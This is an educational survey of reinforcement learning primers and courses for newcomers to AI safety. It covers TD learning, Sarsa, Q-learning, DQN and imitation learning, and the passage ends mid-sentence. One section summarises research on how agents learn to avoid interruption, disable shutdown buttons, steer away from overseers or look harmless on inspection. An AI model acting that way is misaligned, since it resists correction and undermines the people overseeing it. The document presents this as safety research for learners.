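# Reinforcement learning primers for people entering AI safety

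## Reinforcement learning in outline and the primers that teach it

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. The program isn't shown the correct action. It tries something, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts so that actions that brought a high reward become more likely. Researchers have used RL to train programs that play Go, Dota and Atari games and to control robots, and AI laboratories now use it on language models as well. People who want to work on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, have long been advised to learn RL early, usually from one of a handful of primers (textbooks, lecture series, courses and tutorials for beginners). The best-known primers teach with games and simulated robots, although most of the RL that safety researchers now study happens in language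 models.

Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), defines the subject as learning "how to map situations to actions" so as to maximise a numerical reward. The learner has to discover good actions by trying them, and an action may bring reward only much later, because it affects the next situation and all those that follow. A chess player who gives up a rook, for example, may see no benefit until twenty moves later. Sutton and Barto warn that "reinforcement learning" refers to a problem, the methods that work on it, and the field that studies both, and that many confusions come from failing to distinguish the problem from the methods. The warning is particularly relevant to language models, where engineers have kept several of the methods but changed the problem considerably.

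### The loop of situation, action and reward

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of the online primer Spinning Up in Deep RL, describes the basic set-up as a loop between an agent and an environment. The agent is the program that learns, and the environment is the world it acts in, such as a video game. At each step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action. The environment changes in response, though it may also change on its own, and the agent receives a reward.

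A situation is technically called a *state*, meaning a complete description of the environment. An observation is a description that may leave things out. In an Atari game, the observation is the pixels on the screen; for a robot, it might be the angles and velocities of the joints. Much of the literature uses *s* for both, even where the program has access only to the observation, and OpenAI cautions beginners about this.

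The loop is formally described as a Markov decision process, which has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after a given state and action, and a probability distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A single frame of the video game Pong does not meet this condition because it does not show which way the ball is moving. Sutton and Barto combine transitions and rewards into one function, p(s′, r | s, a), the joint probability of the next state and the reward, so a learner who moves between the two primers has to translate the notation.

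A *policy*, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each situation s. In deep RL, a deep neural network serves as the policy or estimates how good situations are, and learning means changing the network's weights. In a game with a fixed list of moves, the network outputs a score for each move, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the program draws a move according to them. A robot's motors take continuous values, so the network usually outputs an average for each command and the program adds random noise to it. Some algorithms work directly with only one of these two kinds of action. A language model chooses from a fixed list, as in the game example. It outputs a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and the program draws the next token.

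A *rollout* is one recorded run of a policy, from the starting state through each action and new state to the end. Many authors say "trajectory" or "episode" instead. The probability of a rollout is a product:

P(rollout) = P(start) × π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

Training can change only the π factors in it. The environment sets the others, and in most of the primers' problems the learner does not know these and can only sample from them.

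### Returns, values and advantages

The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given step on. Often a discount factor gamma (γ), a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In a simple game, a piece reaches the exit of a corridor in three moves. The first two moves give no reward and the third gives a reward of 10. With gamma at 0.9, the return from the start is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. The return is 9 from the second move and 10 from the third. Without discounting, it would be 10 from every move.

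OpenAI gives two reasons to discount future rewards. Cash now is better than cash later, and an endless sum of rewards may otherwise grow without limit. With a discount factor (gamma) of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to exactly 10. In practice, deep RL algorithms often aim to maximize the undiscounted return but use a discount in their estimates.

Because policies and environments involve chance, the same policy produces different returns on different runs. The goal of RL is therefore to find the policy with the highest *expected* return. A *value function* estimates this expected return. V(s) is the expected return from situation s if the agent follows its policy from there on. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in situation s, whether or not the policy would have chosen it, and then follows the policy. The optimal versions, V\* and Q\*, assume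 the best possible policy afterwards. Knowing Q\* is enough to solve the problem, because the agent can then choose the action with the highest Q\* in each situation.

The value of a situation equals the expected reward for the next step plus gamma times the expected value of the situation that follows. This is the Bellman equation. In the corridor, it gives 8.1 = 0 + 0.9 × 9. Many RL algorithms learn by adjusting their value estimates to better satisfy the Bellman equation. A network trained to estimate values is called a *critic*.

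The *advantage* of an action is its value minus the average for the situation, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose the first cell of the corridor also has a side door that ends the game with nothing, and the policy takes the door half the time. Walking on is worth 8.1 and the door 0, so the situation is worth 4.05, and the advantages are +4.05 for walking on and −4.05 for the door. If the policy improves until it walks on nine times in ten, the situation is worth 7.29, and the advantages become +0.81 for walking on and −7.29 for the door. Walking on is still worth 8.1, but its advantage has shrunk because the average has risen, so there is less left to learn from it.

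Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's weights directly, making actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely.

### Whose data, and how many steps

A learner can gather data with one policy and use them to improve another. Sutton and Barto write *b* for the behaviour policy, which picks the actions, and π for the target policy, which is the one being studied. Learning is *on-policy* if the data come from the current policy and *off-policy* if they come from a different one, such as an older version or a human player. Off-policy learning can reuse old rollouts, so it needs far fewer new ones, but it has to correct for the difference between the two policies. A common correction weights each recorded action by the ratio π(a | s) / b(a | s). Suppose the old policy walked on down a corridor half the time and left through a side door the other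 half, while the new policy walks on nine times in ten. Each recorded step down the corridor then counts 1.8 times, and each recorded exit counts 0.2 times.

A *bandit* is a decision problem with a single step, in which the learner chooses one action and receives one reward. The name comes from slot machines, and Sutton and Barto open the technical part of their book with a row of them. The player does not know each machine's expected reward and can only estimate it with a running average of the rewards from past pulls, so every pull of the machine that looks best is a pull not used to find a better one. In a *contextual* bandit, the learner sees a situation before it chooses, but its choice does not affect which situation comes next. The return in a bandit is the single reward, so there is nothing for gamma to discount and no later state whose value needs estimating.

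### Why language models put the match in question

Most of the work that safety researchers study rewards language models in one of two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. RL then trains the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. With verifiable rewards, a program determines the reward by checking the response, for instance by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running tests on code.

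The vocabulary above roughly fits both cases. The language model is the policy, the prompt and the text so far are the state, and a written response is a rollout. But there is almost no environment, since the next state is the old text plus the token just sampled, with no physics and no opponent. The reward usually arrives once, at the end. Treating each token as an action gives a decision process of several thousand steps. Treating the whole response as one action gives a contextual bandit, for which much of what a beginner learns about Bellman equations is of little use. Some of it becomes useful again when a language model calls tools or browses the web, because something outside the model then responds. The source of the reward also differs, since a game's score is part of the game, while a reward model is an estimate that can be wrong.

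Deep RL primers and language model training overlap more in their methods than in their problems. The primers commonly teach Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm that removes the incentive to move far from the policy that gathered the data. PPO has also been widely used in RLHF. Work on reasoning models often uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that needs no critic.

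### The main primers

Sutton and Barto's book is the oldest of the four primers in the table below, and others draw on it. The first edition appeared in 1998, and the second, twice as long, in 2018. Sutton and Barto wrote it for readers in all the neighbouring disciplines and put the harder mathematics in shaded boxes that readers can skip. The book's web page has a free PDF, errata and code. Sutton and Barto also send their solutions for a chapter to readers who first submit their own.

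David Silver of DeepMind taught his lecture course at University College London (UCL). The recording dates from 2015 and has ten parts, according to *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning with David Silver* (2020), a blog post that repeats DeepMind's own description. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning*, a student's page of notes on the lectures, lists Sutton and Barto as one of two textbooks and a case study of classic games as the last lecture. Groups can also use the videos to study together. In Årzén's *Study Circle in Reinforcement Learning*, participants at Lund University watch one lecture before each meeting, then discuss it and the exercises. DeepMind and UCL have since made a successor with 13 lectures and more on deep RL, according to *DeepMind's Reinforcement Learning Lecture Series 2021*.

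OpenAI released *Spinning Up in Deep RL* in November 2018, partly in response to people who asked how to start in AI safety. The announcement promised a resource to let "anyone" become a skilled practitioner, but the primer's introduction says that students first need some mathematics, programming and ordinary deep learning. Spinning Up aims to take students from knowing what an algorithm does to being able to write it, using short, self-contained programs that stay close to the pseudocode.

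Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine-learning models and datasets, released its course later; KDnuggets' *HuggingFace Has Launched a Free Deep Reinforcement Learning Course* (2022) reported the launch in May of that year. In the first unit, *Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, beginners train a simulated lander to touch down on the Moon and then upload the result. Learners need good Python skills and the basics of deep learning and PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning Course*, the guide to the first version. Simonini and Sanseviero (2023), in *The Hugging Face Deep Reinforcement Learning Class*, say that the theory and exercises still work, but the leaderboard and the matches between learners' agents do not.

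| | *Reinforcement Learning* | Silver's lectures | Spinning Up | Hugging Face course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Sutton and Barto | David Silver | OpenAI | Simonini and Sanseviero |
| Year | 1998; second edition 2018 | 2015 | 2018; PyTorch code 2020 | 2022; second version from December 2022 |
| Format | Textbook, 17 chapters with exercises | Ten video lectures, slides, exercises | Website with essays, reading list, code and a few exercises | Eight units, each with article, video and notebook |
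| Prerequisites | Some probability | University level; Sutton and Barto as a textbook | Some mathematics, programming and deep learning | Good Python; basics of deep learning and PyTorch |
| Main tasks | Bandits, grid worlds, tic-tac-toe; case studies of backgammon, Atari and Go | Small worked examples; classic games | Simulated robots | Grid worlds, lunar lander, Atari, simulated robots |
| Price | PDF free, print edition on sale | Free | Free | Free, certificate included |
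| Upkeep | Errata online, official solutions incomplete (March 2025) | A fixed recording; successor series in 2021 | Maintenance mode, no major update planned (April 2026) | Low maintenance, some features broken (November 2025) |

None of the four takes language models as its main subject, and judging by the upkeep row, none is likely to soon. Hugging Face added a page on RLHF, but in a closing unit whose *Introduction* describes it as optional. In June 2026 Hugging Face still listed the deep RL course, next to a separate course on language models. Someone who works through one of these primers today therefore gets training in games and control. Which parts of that training carry over to language models?

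## Sutton and Barto's textbook

About a tenth of Sutton and Barto's book covers most of what carries over to language models, and a beginner who starts at the front must read 320 pages before reaching the most useful chapter. Some of those earlier pages are still worth a safety learner's time because they cover Sarsa and Q-learning, two old algorithms that differ in one term and can behave quite differently when a human overrides the program.

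### What the book contains and asks of the reader

After an introductory chapter, Sutton and Barto divide the 2018 edition into three parts. Part I (chapters 2 to 8) covers problems small enough for a table with one number for every situation, or for every action in every situation. Part II (chapters 9 to 13) replaces the table with a function that has adjustable weights, which can handle problems too large for a table, such as Go, and ends with policy gradients. Part III (chapters 14 to 17) relates the subject to psychology and neuroscience, then covers case studies and open problems. The section on neural networks is about five pages long. Someone who finishes the book can write a program that learns to navigate a small grid, but may never have trained a neural network.

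Sutton and Barto assume no mathematics beyond elementary probability, such as the expectation of a random variable. They add that chapter 9 is much easier for readers who know something about neural networks or another kind of supervised learning (learning from examples with the right answers attached). They also strongly recommend the exercises, so in practice a reader has to be able to program. In one exercise, the reader works out whether Q-learning and Sarsa become the same algorithm if the program always picks the action that looks best. In another, the reader adds diagonal moves to a grid with a crosswind.

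Readers studying alone have a harder time checking their answers. Instructors can get solution manuals, while other readers depend on the solution exchange, whose official set is incomplete. Unofficial answers can be wrong, and *Sutton Barto RL Solutions*, a reader's answers to chapter 2, carries a warning not to treat them as a reference. The programming exercises are easier to check because the book often gives results for comparison. On the windy grid, for example, the shortest route takes 15 steps, and a Sarsa program that keeps exploring should settle at about 17. A reader can reproduce those figures before changing the grid.

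Sutton and Barto's web page lists the 2018 edition of their textbook as current, and the only other edition it offers is from 1998.

### From the Bellman equation to the temporal-difference update

The Bellman equation ties the value of a situation to the value of the one that follows. Written out in full, with Sutton and Barto's notation for the environment, it is

V(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) Σ_{s′,r} p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γV(s′)]

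The outer sum averages over the actions that the policy might take, and the inner sum averages over what the environment might do next.

A different version describes the best possible policy. It has a maximum where the first has an average over the policy's actions:

Q\*(s, a) = Σ_{s′,r} p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γ max_{a′} Q\*(s′, a′)]

Both equations contain p, the probabilities of what the environment will do. If a program knows p, it can go through the states again and again, replacing each estimate with the right-hand side until the numbers stop changing. This is dynamic programming, the subject of chapter 4. Usually the program does not know p and has to learn from experience. Monte Carlo methods (chapter 5) play to the end and move each estimate towards the return that actually followed. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Sutton and Barto regard as the one idea most central and novel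 to the field, waits only one step:

V(S) ← V(S) + α [R + γV(S′) − V(S)]

Here R is the reward just received, S′ is the next state, and α is the step size, which sets how far the estimate moves. The bracket is the TD error, the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better-informed one made of one real reward and the current estimate for the next state. Sutton and Barto write that TD methods "learn a guess from a guess," which they call bootstrapping.

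Sutton and Barto's main illustration is a drive home from work. The driver leaves the highway after 20 minutes and expects to drive for another 15. Ten minutes later, stuck behind a truck, the driver expects another 10. The drive from the exit ends up taking 23 minutes. With a step size of 0.5, a Monte Carlo learner compares 15 with 23 and raises its estimate for the exit to 19, but only after the car is home. A TD learner compares 15 with the 10 minutes just driven plus the 10 still expected, and raises the estimate to 17.5 while the car is still behind the truck.

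From the exit onwards, the TD errors in this example are 5, 3 and 0 minutes, which add up to the Monte Carlo error of 8. Sutton and Barto show that TD errors always add up to the Monte Carlo error if later errors are discounted by gamma and the estimates stay fixed during the run. This identity matters because PPO programs usually estimate advantages with sums of TD errors.

Learning from guesses can be slow at first. In another example, a walker starts in the middle of a row of five cells, A to E, and steps left or right at random. Leaving at the right end earns a reward of 1, and leaving at the left earns 0. All the estimates start at 0.5. If the first walk ends on the left, only the estimate for A changes, from 0.5 to 0.45 with a step size of 0.1. On every earlier step, the reward is 0 and the two cells have the same estimate, so the TD error is 0. Information about the ending moves back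 one cell at a time. Even so, when Sutton and Barto averaged 100 runs of this task, TD learning was consistently more accurate than Monte Carlo. They add that nobody has proved that TD learning is faster in general, but in practice it usually is on tasks that involve chance.

### Sarsa, Q-learning and the cliff

The update above estimates how good a given policy is. To find a better policy, a program can keep a table of action values, Q(s, a), and mostly take the action with the highest estimated value. It also has to try other actions now and then, or it would never correct an estimate that was too low. The usual rule, called ε-greedy, is to pick an action at random with a small probability ε and the highest-valued action otherwise.

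Sarsa and Q-learning both learn such a table:

Sarsa: Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α [R + γQ(S′, A′) − Q(S, A)]

Q-learning: Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α [R + γ max_a Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)]

In Sarsa, A′ is the action the program takes next. The name stands for state, action, reward, state, action, the five items used in one update. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, uses the highest value available in the next state, whichever action the program then takes. Sarsa is on-policy because it estimates the value of the policy in use, including its random moves, while Q-learning is off-policy because it estimates the value of the best policy while following a different one.

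Sutton and Barto compare Q-learning and Sarsa on a grid with the start at one end of the bottom row and the goal at the other. The squares between them are a cliff. Each move gives a reward of −1, but moving into the cliff gives −100 and sends the program back to the start. Rewards are not discounted, and ε is 0.1. Q-learning learns the shortest route, along the edge of the cliff, while Sarsa learns a longer one through the upper part of the grid.

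A single update shows how they differ. Suppose a program has just moved to a square on the edge. The old value of that move was −10, the reward is −1, and the step size is 0.5. The best action from the new square has a value of −4, but this time the random rule picks the step over the cliff, which has a value of −100.

- Q-learning: −10 + 0.5 × (−1 − 4 + 10) = −7.5
- Sarsa: −10 + 0.5 × (−1 − 100 + 10) = −55.5

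After the same move and the same reward, Q-learning raises its estimate of the move's value, while Sarsa lowers its estimate sharply.

Sarsa rarely makes a correction that large. With four possible moves and ε at 0.1, the program steps off the edge from any given edge square one time in forty. But a 1-in-40 chance of losing 100 points lowers the expected score by 2.5 points, more than the move itself does. Walking one row higher adds two moves to the whole trip and avoids most of that risk, because a single slip from there doesn't reach the cliff. Sarsa's values account for slips, so the detour gets the higher value. Q-learning uses the maximum, which leaves slips out, so its values are correct for a program that never moves at random. The program being trained still makes random moves, so it keeps falling off the cliff.

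Sarsa takes the detour only because of the random moves. Sutton and Barto note that if ε shrinks gradually to zero, both algorithms end up on the edge. This also helps with the exercise about always picking the best-looking action, where A′ is the action with the maximum value and the two updates have the same target. The algorithms can still differ because Sarsa chooses its next action before the update and Q-learning chooses afterwards. If a move leaves the program where it was, the update can change which action looks best, so the two may choose differently.

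A variant called Expected Sarsa replaces the value of the action taken with the average value of all the actions the policy might take, weighted by their probabilities. If the two remaining moves from the edge square are each worth −6, the average is 0.925 × (−4) + 0.025 × (−6 − 6 − 100) = −6.5, and the update gives −8.75. The estimate still accounts for the danger, but it no longer makes occasional large jumps. In the cliff task, this lets Expected Sarsa use a step size of 1, while ordinary Sarsa does well in the long run only with a small step size.

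Taking a maximum also makes Q-learning overestimate values. In Sutton and Barto's example, the program can go right and get 0, or go left and then choose among many actions whose rewards average −0.1 but vary widely at random. Some of those actions give high rewards the first few times by luck. Q-learning uses the highest estimate to value going left, so left looks better than right, and at first the program goes left far more often. Keeping two tables with separate data, one to choose the action and one to value it, largely removes the error. The same error occurs when someone selects the highest of many scores from an imperfect reward model.

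### Which chapters lead to language models

| Part of the book | Subject | Use in training language models |
|---|---|---|
| Section 2.8 | Gradient bandits | Direct: treats a choice as a single step and compares its reward with an average |
| Chapter 3 | Markov decision processes | Direct: the vocabulary of states, policies, returns and values |
| Section 5.5 | Importance sampling | Direct: PPO uses the ratio between new and old probabilities |
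| Sections 6.1–6.2 | TD learning for a fixed policy | Direct where a critic is in use |
| Sections 6.4–6.5 | Sarsa and Q-learning | Slight in common training code; relevant to arguments about oversight |
| Chapters 4 and 8 | Dynamic programming and tabular planning | Slight: there is no table, and the next state is simply the longer text |
| Chapter 12 | Eligibility traces | Indirect: the λ in PPO's usual advantage estimate comes from this line of work |
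| Chapter 13 | Policy gradients | Direct: PPO and GRPO both belong to this family |

Section 2.8 is only four pages long, and of everything in Part I it is probably the closest to language-model training. A gradient bandit does not estimate what each action is worth. It keeps a preference H(a) for each action and turns the preferences into probabilities with softmax. After choosing action A and receiving reward R, the program compares R with the average reward so far, R̄:

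H(A) ← H(A) + α (R − R̄)(1 − π(A))

H(a) ← H(a) − α (R − R̄) π(a), for every other action a

Suppose two actions are equally likely, the step size is 0.5, the reward is 1 and the average reward is 0.4. The preference for the chosen action rises by 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the preference for the other falls by 0.15. The chosen action's probability rises from 50% to about 57%. A reward below the average would have lowered it. GRPO similarly compares a response's score with those of other responses to the same prompt, but it adjusts a network's weights instead of a short list of preferences. Chapter 13 extends the idea from one step to many and introduces methods that combine a policy with a critic. OpenAI's Spinning Up derives the policy gradient for readers who plan to program it right away.

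Sutton and Barto's suggestions for shorter courses miss these sections. For one semester they recommend the first ten chapters, but policy gradients come in chapter 13. For a broader course they recommend chapter 1, chapter 2 up to section 2.4, chapter 3 and a selection from the rest, so the gradient bandit is easy to miss as well. These routes make sense for students of the whole subject, and Sutton and Barto call chapter 6 the most important. Someone who wants to understand RLHF could read chapter 1, all of chapter 2, chapter 3, sections 5.5 and 6.1 to 6.5, and chapter 13, and return to the rest when a paper requires it.

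### Whether the older algorithms are worth learning

Readers in AI safety disagree about the textbook's older material. Even people who consider it the best RL textbook they have read complain that it is superficial and was already dated in 2018, and that it spends a long time on methods such as Sarsa that they hardly ever saw again. A learner can spend weeks on action values and then discover that much recent work uses policy gradients. Defenders reply that Sarsa is still worth learning because it behaves quite differently from Q-learning in ways that matter for safety, such as whether an agent would learn to manipulate its overseers to avoid being turned off.

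*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016), part of a mathematical literature on how interruptions affect learning, describes a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors. The designers still want the boxes from outside, but the interruptions lower the average reward for outdoor work, so the robot may learn to stay inside. In a worse case, an agent might learn to disable its shutdown button.

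Orseau and Armstrong use a two-state example to show that ordinary reward maximisation is enough to make an agent avoid interruption. In state 1, the agent can receive a reward of 0.9 and stay, or receive 1 and move to state 2. In state 2, it can receive 1 and continue, but an operator may force it to take an action with a reward of 0. With gamma at 0.5, receiving 1 every time is worth 2, and staying in state 1 is worth 1.8. If the operator intervenes at least half the time, the first plan is worth less than 1.75. The agent then gets the most reward by staying in state 1, where nobody interrupts it.

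Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy rather than as part of the environment. An agent is then safely interruptible if it learns to act, in the long run, as though it would not be interrupted again. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning has this property as long as it keeps trying every action in every state. Sarsa lacks it but can gain it with a simple modification. The difference is the same as in the cliff example. Sarsa's update uses the action the agent actually takes next, so a forced action lowers the value of whatever led to it, just as a random slip does. Q-learning's update uses the highest-valued next action, whether or not the agent takes it.

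Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, find that the name of an algorithm is a weaker guide to an agent's behavior than it appears, even though the defenders of Sarsa seem to be right so far. They extend the Markov decision process with a function that gives the action actually carried out when the policy selects a different one. This function can represent a human override, a rule that blocks certain actions, a damaged motor or the random moves of exploration, so the framework also covers the cliff task. They then compare the behavior that different learning objectives produce.

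Q-learning ends up with the policy that would be best if nobody modified any actions. The policy Sarsa learns depends on whether its update uses the action that was executed or one drawn from the policy. This distinction does not arise in the textbook, because in an ordinary problem the selected action is the one executed. If the update uses the executed action, the learned values reflect the interventions, and the agent has an incentive to steer towards situations where overseers interfere less. If the update draws the next action from the policy, Sarsa learns the same policy as Q-learning, even though it still learns on-policy. Langlois and Everitt thus show that the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning does not predict whether an algorithm takes modifications into account. Leike and colleagues had suspected that this difference was responsible when, in an earlier experiment,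 Sarsa took modifications into account and Q-learning did not.

Methods that search for the policy with the most total reward, such as evolution strategies, create the broadest incentive to avoid intervention. They can select policies that hide from oversight or disable an off switch in advance, and policies whose structure is adapted to get past the overseer, for example by looking harmless on inspection.

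Q-learning's approach has a drawback too. Langlois and Everitt point out that an agent that ignores changes to its actions will also fail to notice and avoid damage to itself. In the cliff example, this is why the program keeps walking along the edge even though it falls off. Whether an algorithm should ignore interference depends on the source, but Q-learning's update rule treats a supervisor's override and a broken motor alike.

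The defenders' claim therefore holds for Sarsa in its usual form, under fairly narrow conditions. The proofs for both algorithms concern finite problems where the program can keep exploring, and Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have specified the reward correctly. The interruption must also act on the agent's choice of action. If the rain and the shutdown were part of how the warehouse worked, Q-learning would account for them like any other feature of the task, and the robot could learn to stay indoors.

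Neither paper is about language models, and PPO and GRPO use neither Q-learning's maximum nor Sarsa's table, so a learner cannot predict from chapter 6 how a chatbot will respond to oversight. But the learner can still check in the training code whether, when a filter or a person replaces part of a model's output, the update credits the text the model wrote or the text that replaced it. Sections 6.4 and 6.5 and the cliff example are worth a safety learner's time, since the sections take only a few pages and the example is a short program to write, even if the chapters on planning and eligibility traces can wait.

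## University lecture series

Several free university courses teach much of the theory in Sutton and Barto's book and then go on to deep RL. Stanford's CS224R leads most directly to work on language models, since students can train one with RL as their final project. Teachers still recommend the older courses too. Georgia Tech's *Syllabus for DRL Humanoid Robotics* (2026) lists David Silver's lectures from 2015 along with Stanford's CS234 and Berkeley's CS285, which Sergey Levine teaches.

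### What each course covers and what an outsider can use

A few terms recur in the syllabuses. *Actor-critic* methods train a policy together with a critic. *Model-based* RL learns to predict what the environment will do next and plans with those predictions. *Offline* RL learns from a fixed collection of old rollouts, and *imitation learning* copies an expert's actions without a reward.

| Course | Order of main topics | Material open to outsiders |
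|---|---|---|
| Silver, UCL, 2015 | Markov decision processes, dynamic programming, TD learning and control, function approximation, policy gradients, planning, exploration, classic games | Videos and slides |
| DeepMind and UCL, 2021 | Exploration, dynamic programming, TD learning and control, function approximation, model-based RL, policy gradients, off-policy learning, deep RL | Videos and slides |
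| CS285, Berkeley | Imitation, policy gradients, actor-critic, Q-learning, model-based RL, exploration, offline RL | Videos and programming projects |
| CS234, Stanford, winter 2026 | Planning with tables, Q-learning, policy gradients, imitation and offline RL, RLHF, exploration, tree search, alignment | Schedule; slides and recordings from earlier years |
| CS224R, Stanford, spring 2026 | Imitation, policy gradients, actor-critic, Q-learning, offline RL, reward learning, language models, model-based RL, robots | Homework with code; videos from 2025; project reports |

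Silver's course and its 2021 successor, taught by Hado van Hasselt, Diana Borsa and Matteo Hessel, stay closest to the textbook. According to Czech Technical University, the 2021 lectures closely follow Sutton and Barto's second edition. Someone who has read the book therefore gets mostly a second explanation of it, plus two lectures on deep RL at the end. Class Central lists a third DeepMind and UCL series, with ten lectures, so a search for "the DeepMind course" may lead to any of the three. The lecture titles in Silver's course and the 2021 series don't mention language models.

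The Berkeley and Stanford courses require more of a beginner. csdiy.wiki's *CS285*, a self-study guide, estimates 80 hours for Levine's course and its five programming projects, and lists Berkeley's introductory AI and machine learning courses as prerequisites. Stanford's *CS 224R Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires machine learning and some deep learning, and refers students who are new to RL to chapters 3 and 4 of Sutton and Barto. But these courses reach the useful methods sooner. CS224R teaches policy gradients in its third lecture, CS234 in its fifth and Silver in his seventh.

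These courses' coverage of language models varies greatly by year. Stanford's *Course Description & Logistics* gives a draft winter 2026 schedule for CS234 that includes RLHF and a lecture on alignment near the end, and the assignments cover the basics of RLHF training. CS224R goes further, with one lecture on training from preferences and another on reasoning. In its default project, students implement a basic RL set-up for a language model and then try to improve it. One project report that Stanford posted online describes training a model on Countdown, a number puzzle, with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each response's score with the average of the others. Levine revises CS285 regularly, so a learner should check the latest schedule before judging the course by an old recording.

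People who follow these courses without enrolling have nobody to mark their work. In *Lecture 1*, Silver splits the grade equally between coursework and an exam. CS224R students submit homework to a grading site and can ask about twenty teaching assistants for help. Both Stanford courses forbid students to post solutions. For CS285, the open-source code index Ecosyste.ms lists one student's answers, but they were last changed in February 2023 and may not match the current projects. Outsiders also need to find their own computing power, for which the second CS224R assignment has a separate guide.

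People studying outside a university can find substitutes for classmates. A study group on Meetup works from YouTube recordings of CS234 and CS224R, and *CS285*, a set of student notes, recommends Levine's recordings partly for the questions other students ask in them. The 2026 recordings of CS224R are on Stanford's internal site, but Liu (2026) has published notes on that year's lectures, *CS 224R*. Someone entering AI safety who knows some PyTorch could watch the 2025 videos up to the language-model lectures, do the 2026 homework and then attempt the default project. Silver's lectures are a better start for someone who finds the notation hard.

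### Deep Q-learning and the deadly triad

Atari screens can show far too many different pictures for the table that textbook Q-learning uses, so a *deep Q-network* (DQN) takes in the pixels and outputs an estimated value for every joystick move. Training works as regression. For each recorded step from s to s′, with action a and reward r, the program computes a target

y = r + γ max_{a′} Q(s′, a′)

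and adjusts the weights to shrink the squared error (y − Q(s, a))². It treats y as a fixed number, as if someone had measured it. But y comes out of the same network, so every adjustment to the weights also moves the targets.

DQN has two parts that make this more stable. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) describes the first, a *replay buffer* that stores past steps. The program trains on random batches from the buffer, which mix steps from different moments of play, because consecutive frames are nearly identical. It can also use each step more than once. The second part, which the 2015 version of DQN used, is a *target network*. The program computes y with this older copy of the network and updates the copy only occasionally, so the targets stay fixed between updates.

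The replay buffer makes learning more off-policy because its stored steps come from older policies. Sutton and Barto use the name *deadly triad* for the combination of function approximation (such as a neural network in place of a table), bootstrapping and off-policy data. With all three, value estimates can grow without limit.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt et al., 2018) uses a two-state example to show how value estimates can diverge. The first state's estimated value is w and the second's is 2w, where w is a single learned weight. The first state leads to the second, and every reward is 0, so the correct w is 0. Suppose w starts at 1, the discount factor gamma is 0.9 and the step size is 0.1. The target for the first state is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which is higher than its current value of 1, so w rises to 1.08. The second state's estimate then rises to 2.16,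 which raises the next target. If the program updates only the first state, w grows by 8% each time and passes 2,000 within 100 updates.

Removing any one of the three ingredients stops the growth:

- With a table, raising the first state's value would leave the second state's value alone.
- Without bootstrapping, the target would be the actual return, which is 0.
- With on-policy data, the program would also update the second state, several times for each update of the first. If the second state leads back to itself, each of those updates lowers w by about 4%, so two are enough to cancel the rise.

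A target network slows the divergence in this example but does not prevent it. If the program trains until w matches the frozen target before each refresh, w goes from 1 to 1.8, then to 3.24, then to 5.83.

DQN nevertheless learned to play many Atari games, so van Hasselt and colleagues tested how often the triad causes trouble in practice. They ran 336 variants of DQN on each of 57 games, three times each. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and gamma was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. With plain Q-learning, 61% of runs produced estimates beyond that limit. Correcting only for the overestimation that comes from taking a maximum reduced this to 33%, and the versions with a target network were the most stable. No run diverged without bound, though estimates often exceeded a million before returning to plausible values. Larger networks were less stable, although van Hasselt and colleagues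 had expected the opposite.

Convergence proofs cover only some of the methods used in practice. In *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021) proved that several algorithms that otherwise diverge will converge with a target network, but only for linear functions, with a modified update to the target network and a penalty on large weights. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it a common mistake to assume that guarantees for tables also hold for neural networks. The proof that Q-learning is safely interruptible is one of these guarantees for tables.

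Language-model training rarely uses Q-learning, but parts of the triad can still appear. A critic trained with PPO is a neural network that may learn from its own estimates, and reusing old responses makes its data off-policy. GRPO has no critic, so it cannot fail in this way.

### Imitation learning and compounding errors

CS285 and CS224R both start with imitation learning, which does not appear in the titles of Silver's ten lectures. The simplest form is *behaviour cloning*, in which a program learns by ordinary supervised learning to predict the action an expert took in each recorded situation. When the program acts on its own, a mistake may put it in a situation the expert never encountered. For example, if the expert always kept the car in the middle of the lane, the program has no example of how to recover when it drifts towards the verge.

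Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound, which is that a cloned policy's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. Here T is the number of steps, ε is the policy's error rate averaged over the situations the expert meets, and the loss is at most 1 per step. For an error rate of 0.01 and 100 steps, the bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100, which allows failure at every step.

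The damage depends on when the errors occur. Suppose the policy has a 1% chance of error at each of 100 steps, and any error ruins that step and everything after it. It then loses about 37 steps on average. A policy that always gets the first step wrong, and would make no other mistake on the expert's path, also has an average error rate of 1%, but it loses all 100 steps.

The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

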